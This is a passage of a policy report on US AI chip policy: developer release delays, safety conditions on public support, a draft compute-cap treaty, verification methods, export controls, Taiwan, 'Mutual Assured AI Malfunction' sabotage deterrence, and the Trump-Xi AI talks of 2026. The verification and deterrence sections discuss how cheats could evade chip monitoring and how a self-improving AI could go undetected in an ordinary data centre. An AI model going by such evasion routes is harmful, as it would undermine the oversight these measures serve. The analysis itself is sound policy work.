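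The strongest recent case is Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which gave its partners time to fix software flaws. Anthropic gave up some revenue, which would probably have been harder if a rival had already been selling an equally capable model.

A developer can also delay a model briefly when it has no lead, if it thinks the risk is serious enough. In July 2025, when the strongest downloadable models were Chinese, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. It said it needed more safety tests because nobody can recall weights once they are public. It released the model a few weeks later, in early August.

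All of these were delays in release. A developer that holds back a finished model can still use it to write code and train its successor, so the delay gives outsiders time to prepare but may not slow the development of more dangerous systems. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer stopping training for months to let safety research catch up.

Anthropic's original safety policy said the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped this unconditional promise, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. According to TIME, it now promises to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This supports the idea that a lead makes caution easier. But Anthropic judges for itself whether both conditions hold, and a company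 unsure whether it is ahead could decide that they do not.

The government has done less than the companies to use the lead to gain time. Neither the June order nor the accord's deadlines require anyone to delay a model.

### Safety conditions on public support

The government could ask for safety measures in return for the help it gives. The possibilities differ in which companies they would affect:

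| Support | Possible condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research and factory grants | Build secure identity checks and usage counters into new AI hardware | Most recipients do not design AI chips |
| Share purchases | Independent safety audits and regular reports to the government | The government profits when sales grow |
| Export licences | Buyers abroad report large training runs | Does not cover data centres in the United States |
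| Federal land and faster permits | Developers let CAISI test models before release | Companies can build on private land |

Grants give the government a small opening to set conditions now, because Commerce has not finalized the awards it announced in July. Two of the companies, Kepler and Extropic, are developing memory and processors for AI, and planning a usage counter at this stage would be cheaper than adding one to a finished chip. But neither company makes the chips developers use to train frontier models today.

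Licences give the government far more influence over Nvidia. BIS already requires sellers of H200s to send the chips for testing and to report certain remote users. It could add a condition that foreign data centres report any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute for training. Nvidia would object that this would drive buyers to Huawei, but Huawei currently cannot meet demand even in China.

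Conditions on land and permits would reach the American companies that build frontier models. Biden set a precedent in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres and to require developers there to evaluate the national security risks of their models. Trump's July 2025 order on data centres revoked the scheme before any site had opened. A company that needs electricity quickly might accept such a condition today, since a faster grid connection can be worth more to it than a test costs.

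A "golden share" could give the government influence over a company without a financial interest in its sales. The government took one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 when it allowed Nippon Steel to buy the company. The share pays nothing but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in Nvidia could include a veto over exporting chips that lacked a location check. It would avoid the $574 billion conflict of interest but give one person a great deal of control over the world's supply of AI chips.

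Opponents have several good arguments against safety conditions. Congress wrote the CHIPS Act to build factories, and a court might find that Commerce has no authority to add unrelated demands. Critics of Biden's childcare requirement argued that each extra condition made factories slower and more expensive to build, and a safety condition could do the same. Officials could also write a vague condition and enforce it only against companies they disliked.

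The government might even use its influence to weaken safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful military use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. A government with more control over AI companies could press such demands more effectively.

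A law would avoid some of these problems because it would set the same duties for every large developer, including those that take no public money. Illinois's upcoming audit requirement works this way. Congress could also move export controls out of Commerce, much as in 1974 it separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. BIS would then no longer answer to a secretary who also negotiates chip deals, but the president would still appoint its head, and in Nvidia's case the president himself lobbied the board.

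## Does chip policy help or hinder an agreement with China?

American regulators have no authority over a model that a Chinese company trains in China on Chinese chips. A worldwide limit on the most dangerous AI would need China's consent, and each government would want proof that the other was complying.

Chips could provide much of that proof, because inspectors can find and count them far more easily than software. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. US decisions now about who may buy and make AI chips will therefore affect how well an agreement could work later.

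### A draft treaty

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is more detailed. Under its terms, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 940 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one near the frontier until researchers had learned to control superintelligence, which might take decades.

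The coalition would enforce the limit mainly through chips:

1. Owners report their AI chips, and governments check the reports against sales records, electricity use and intelligence. They can also demand to inspect a suspicious site.
2. Owners move the chips into monitored data centres. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else.
3. Inspectors with continuous access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
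4. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory onwards, so that none go missing.

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match a 10^24 model in under seven months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Compliance with this restriction would be harder to check than the chips, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

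By one estimate, an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might hold for a couple of years before someone else did. Members of a treaty to pause would therefore keep AI chips from countries that stayed out. Export controls would continue under the treaty, and China would help enforce them.

The draft's obvious drawbacks are that it gives up the American lead and that a government could misuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. They also accept that neither government is yet worried enough to sign.

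### Checking what the chips do

An agreement could set a milder rule, such as requiring safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. Inspectors would still have to establish which models a country had trained and whether it had any undeclared chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways of doing this:

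| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work | Neither country may trust chips the other made |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computation and repeat samples of the declared work | They need separate computers that both sides trust |
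| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Each country gathers its own evidence | Other countries may find it hard to confirm |

These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and MIRI's limit is much lower. If inspectors could not account for 1% of the computing in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that share, equal to 1,000 chips, would complete 10^24 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in eight years. A strict limit therefore requires almost perfect accounting, while a looser one is easier to check but permits more dangerous models.

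Baker and colleagues say that the methods based on people need relatively little preparation. They expect that cheats could get around the first three methods until researchers make substantial progress, but they give no estimate in their summary of how many years that will take. As discussed earlier, a firmware feature could reach customers in a year or two, while new circuits would take longer. The MIRI draft would start with human inspectors for this reason, and would build up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with measures to increase transparency and trust. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to depend mostly on inspectors, informants and spies.

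Some of the work has to start before negotiations begin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists methods that will be ready in time only if research begins early. It also recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which it describes as difficult to detect. A database of chip sales would be useful for both export enforcement and a treaty, so the Chip Security Act could help prepare for an agreement even though Congress designed it to stop smuggling.

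### What the controls give Washington to trade

Supporters of export controls can argue that China would have little reason to accept inspections if it could already buy all the chips it wanted. With controls in place, Washington can offer to relax them in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace blanket bans with checks on how customers use their chips. It might, for example, let Alibaba buy 50,000 Blackwells for a data centre where inspectors could confirm that nobody was training a model above an agreed size. Nvidia would get the sale, and Alibaba would get better chips than Huawei can supply.

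The US has already traded export controls for Chinese concessions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. In July 2025 it lifted restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal over rare earths. That November it suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. These deals show that China will make concessions to get American controls lifted, but they also show that it has leverage of its own, and neither deal involved AI safety.

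The US has to offer something China wants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for H200s while it tried to develop its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Permission to buy H200s may therefore be worth little in a negotiation. Blackwells, chipmaking machines or a promise of no further controls would probably be worth more. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" was very important for China (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

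The defence bill now before Congress could make such a trade harder. If it becomes law, Trump could not offer Blackwells to China for 18 months without going back to Congress. But the ban would also make American threats more credible, because Beijing could no longer hope to get the chips by persuading Trump alone.

The controls may also make an agreement easier to enforce by keeping chip production concentrated in a few companies. Inspectors could track most of the world's new AI chips through TSMC, three memory companies and a few packaging plants. Without restrictions on chipmaking machines, China might already have a large chip industry outside that supply chain. Even with so few producers, inspectors might not see where every chip goes, since Huawei was able to buy from TSMC through intermediaries.

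### What the controls have taught China

Chinese leaders wanted independence in chips for years before 2022. In 2016 Xi Jinping called other countries' control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger". He already had some reason for concern, since Washington had blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centres the year before. In 2020 Xi told economic officials to make foreign supply chains more dependent on China, so that it could retaliate if others cut it off. In a speech in April 2025, he called for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, including advanced chips, and warned of AI's unprecedented risks.

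The controls did not create this policy, but they gave private companies a reason to follow it. Most Chinese developers had preferred Nvidia's products, whatever the government wanted. After several rounds of restrictions, they can no longer count on buying them. In December 2024 four Chinese industry associations said that American chips were "no longer safe" or reliable and urged their members to be careful about buying them. Beijing would also distrust a treaty that offered China chips in return for restraint, because it would expect a later American president to stop the supply.

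A separate Chinese supply chain would also make an agreement harder to check. American officials can ask Nvidia and TSMC for their records, but they mostly have to estimate what Huawei and SMIC produce. Checking an agreement would therefore require China to let inspectors into its factories.

Arms control offers a precedent for verifying a limit on AI chips. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what came out without seeing how the factories worked. Inspectors could similarly count AI processors as they left a packaging plant, although processors are far easier to smuggle than missiles. The two superpowers reached that agreement without sharing a supply chain. So if China had its own chip industry, the United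 States could no longer enforce a limit alone, but it would not be impossible to verify one.

Smuggled chips might be a worse problem. The middle estimate is that 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, and their owners have good reason to keep them off any list. That many H100s, gathered in one place, could complete 10^26 operations in three weeks. New chips will soon far outnumber these, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Unrestricted sales would have left better records. A treaty could offer amnesty to owners who declare smuggled chips, though China would first have to admit that it had them.

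The controls have probably made a treaty less urgent for Washington and less attractive to Beijing, but they also give the United States more to offer if it ever wants one. Whether they help depends largely on whether the United States makes that offer before China can manage without American technology. Huawei's current output suggests that China will need years to reach that point.

### Taiwan

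Many people in Taiwan hope that its chip factories protect it. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in 2001 as the "silicon shield". A war would stop the supply of chips that both China and the United States need, which gives China a reason not to attack and the United States a reason to defend the island.

Moving production to Arizona lowers the American cost of a war, but so far only slightly. TSMC's American factories make less than a tenth of its advanced wafers, and the chips still depend on Asian packaging and memory. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for 2nm and better processes would eventually be in Arizona. Earlier, a year without new chips left the United States with about 30% of the compute it had expected. If it could keep receiving 30% of its normal supply, it would instead have

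(1 + 0.3 × 2.3) ÷ 3.3 = 51%.

That is a large improvement, provided that memory still arrived from South Korea, but the United States would still be short of chips.

It is unclear whether making more chips in the United States would make war over Taiwan more likely. If the country had enough chip factories in Arizona, a president might be less willing to fight for Taiwan, but would also find it easier to resist a Chinese blockade, because Beijing could not cripple American AI by blocking shipments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the second argument in September 2025, when he proposed that Taiwan make half of America's chips in the United States. He said the United States could hardly protect Taiwan if it depended on Taiwan for nearly all its chips. Taiwan's government rejected the proposal.

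Export controls also weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" by reducing China's reliance on TSMC. The controls bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for most Chinese customers, so China would lose less AI hardware in a war than the United States would. A blockade could even narrow the American lead. But Chinese companies still depend on TSMC for other chips, such as the 3nm processor in a phone Xiaomi launched in 2025.

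Losing access to chips would also be only part of the economic damage China would suffer in a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by about 17% in the first year and America's by about 7%, through damage to trade and finance as well as the loss of chips. If losses on that scale did not deter Beijing, the prospect of losing access to TSMC probably would not either. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although it sold most of its exported gas to Europe. Shared dependence may discourage leaders who already doubt that a war is worth fighting, but it is a weak deterrent to leaders who consider Taiwan a matter of national unity.

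### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the United States and China might restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country close to superintelligence would threaten every rival, so its rivals would sabotage its project, and that this prospect would deter any country from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

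Sabotage could start with spies or insiders secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, a rival might attack a data centre's cooling or power systems over the internet, and as a last resort it might bomb the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which response, and to build data centres far from cities. They think MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in".

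Deterrence through the threat of sabotage depends on sabotage being easy and doing lasting damage. A training run of GPT-6 Astra's size would take about 300,000 H100s for 90 days, or roughly 3% of the American stock in early 2026. If China destroyed that cluster, the developer could restart from its last saved copy on other chips, perhaps within weeks. China would have to hit many data centres to cause a delay of years, and the United States would treat that as war. Secret tampering might do more damage for less risk, but it can't deter the United States unless the United States knows about the threat.

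It would also be hard to tell when to act. Intelligence agencies can detect a missile launch, but an AI that had begun to improve itself might run in an ordinary data centre and look like any other workload. If a government waited for clear evidence, it might be too late, but acting on weak evidence might start a war over a harmless project. The incentives are also uneven, because China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States and so would lose less in an exchange of attacks on data centres.

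The paper also advises countries to become more competitive in AI, which partly conflicts with its other recommendations because every additional data centre makes a project harder to stop. Export controls leave China with fewer data centres to defend, but they also give it more reason to attack American ones.

MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a stable system. Governments that fear sabotage could have good reason to admit inspectors, who would reassure a rival that nobody was building superintelligence in secret. Those inspections would require the same verification methods that a treaty needs.

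### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. They discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing, and in September the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not shipping, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

The two governments put more in writing in September, when Xi visited Washington. Each published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In both, the governments commit to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses the name "AI Dialogue".

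Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He presumably meant a treaty that would put inspectors in American data centres.

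Before the next meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This gave the dialogue a more useful purpose. Shared tests would not require either side to trust the other's chips, and they could give officials some experience of working together, much like the first stage of the MIRI draft.

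Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve people in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement.

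China's account of the Shenzhen meeting says Xi called on both countries to "guard against security risks" from AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). It mentions neither chips nor the military agreement. In the same meeting, Xi warned the United States to avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Trump also used the wider summit to oppose global AI rules, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

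Chips were not part of any of these agreements. The American rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over AI chips as unresolved. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. These could again include restrictions on minerals, since China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

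Yet the officials who discuss AI safety also negotiate trade. China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent has led much of the American side. The negotiators could exchange chips for inspections, but so far they have kept the two issues separate. Bessent said in November that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027.
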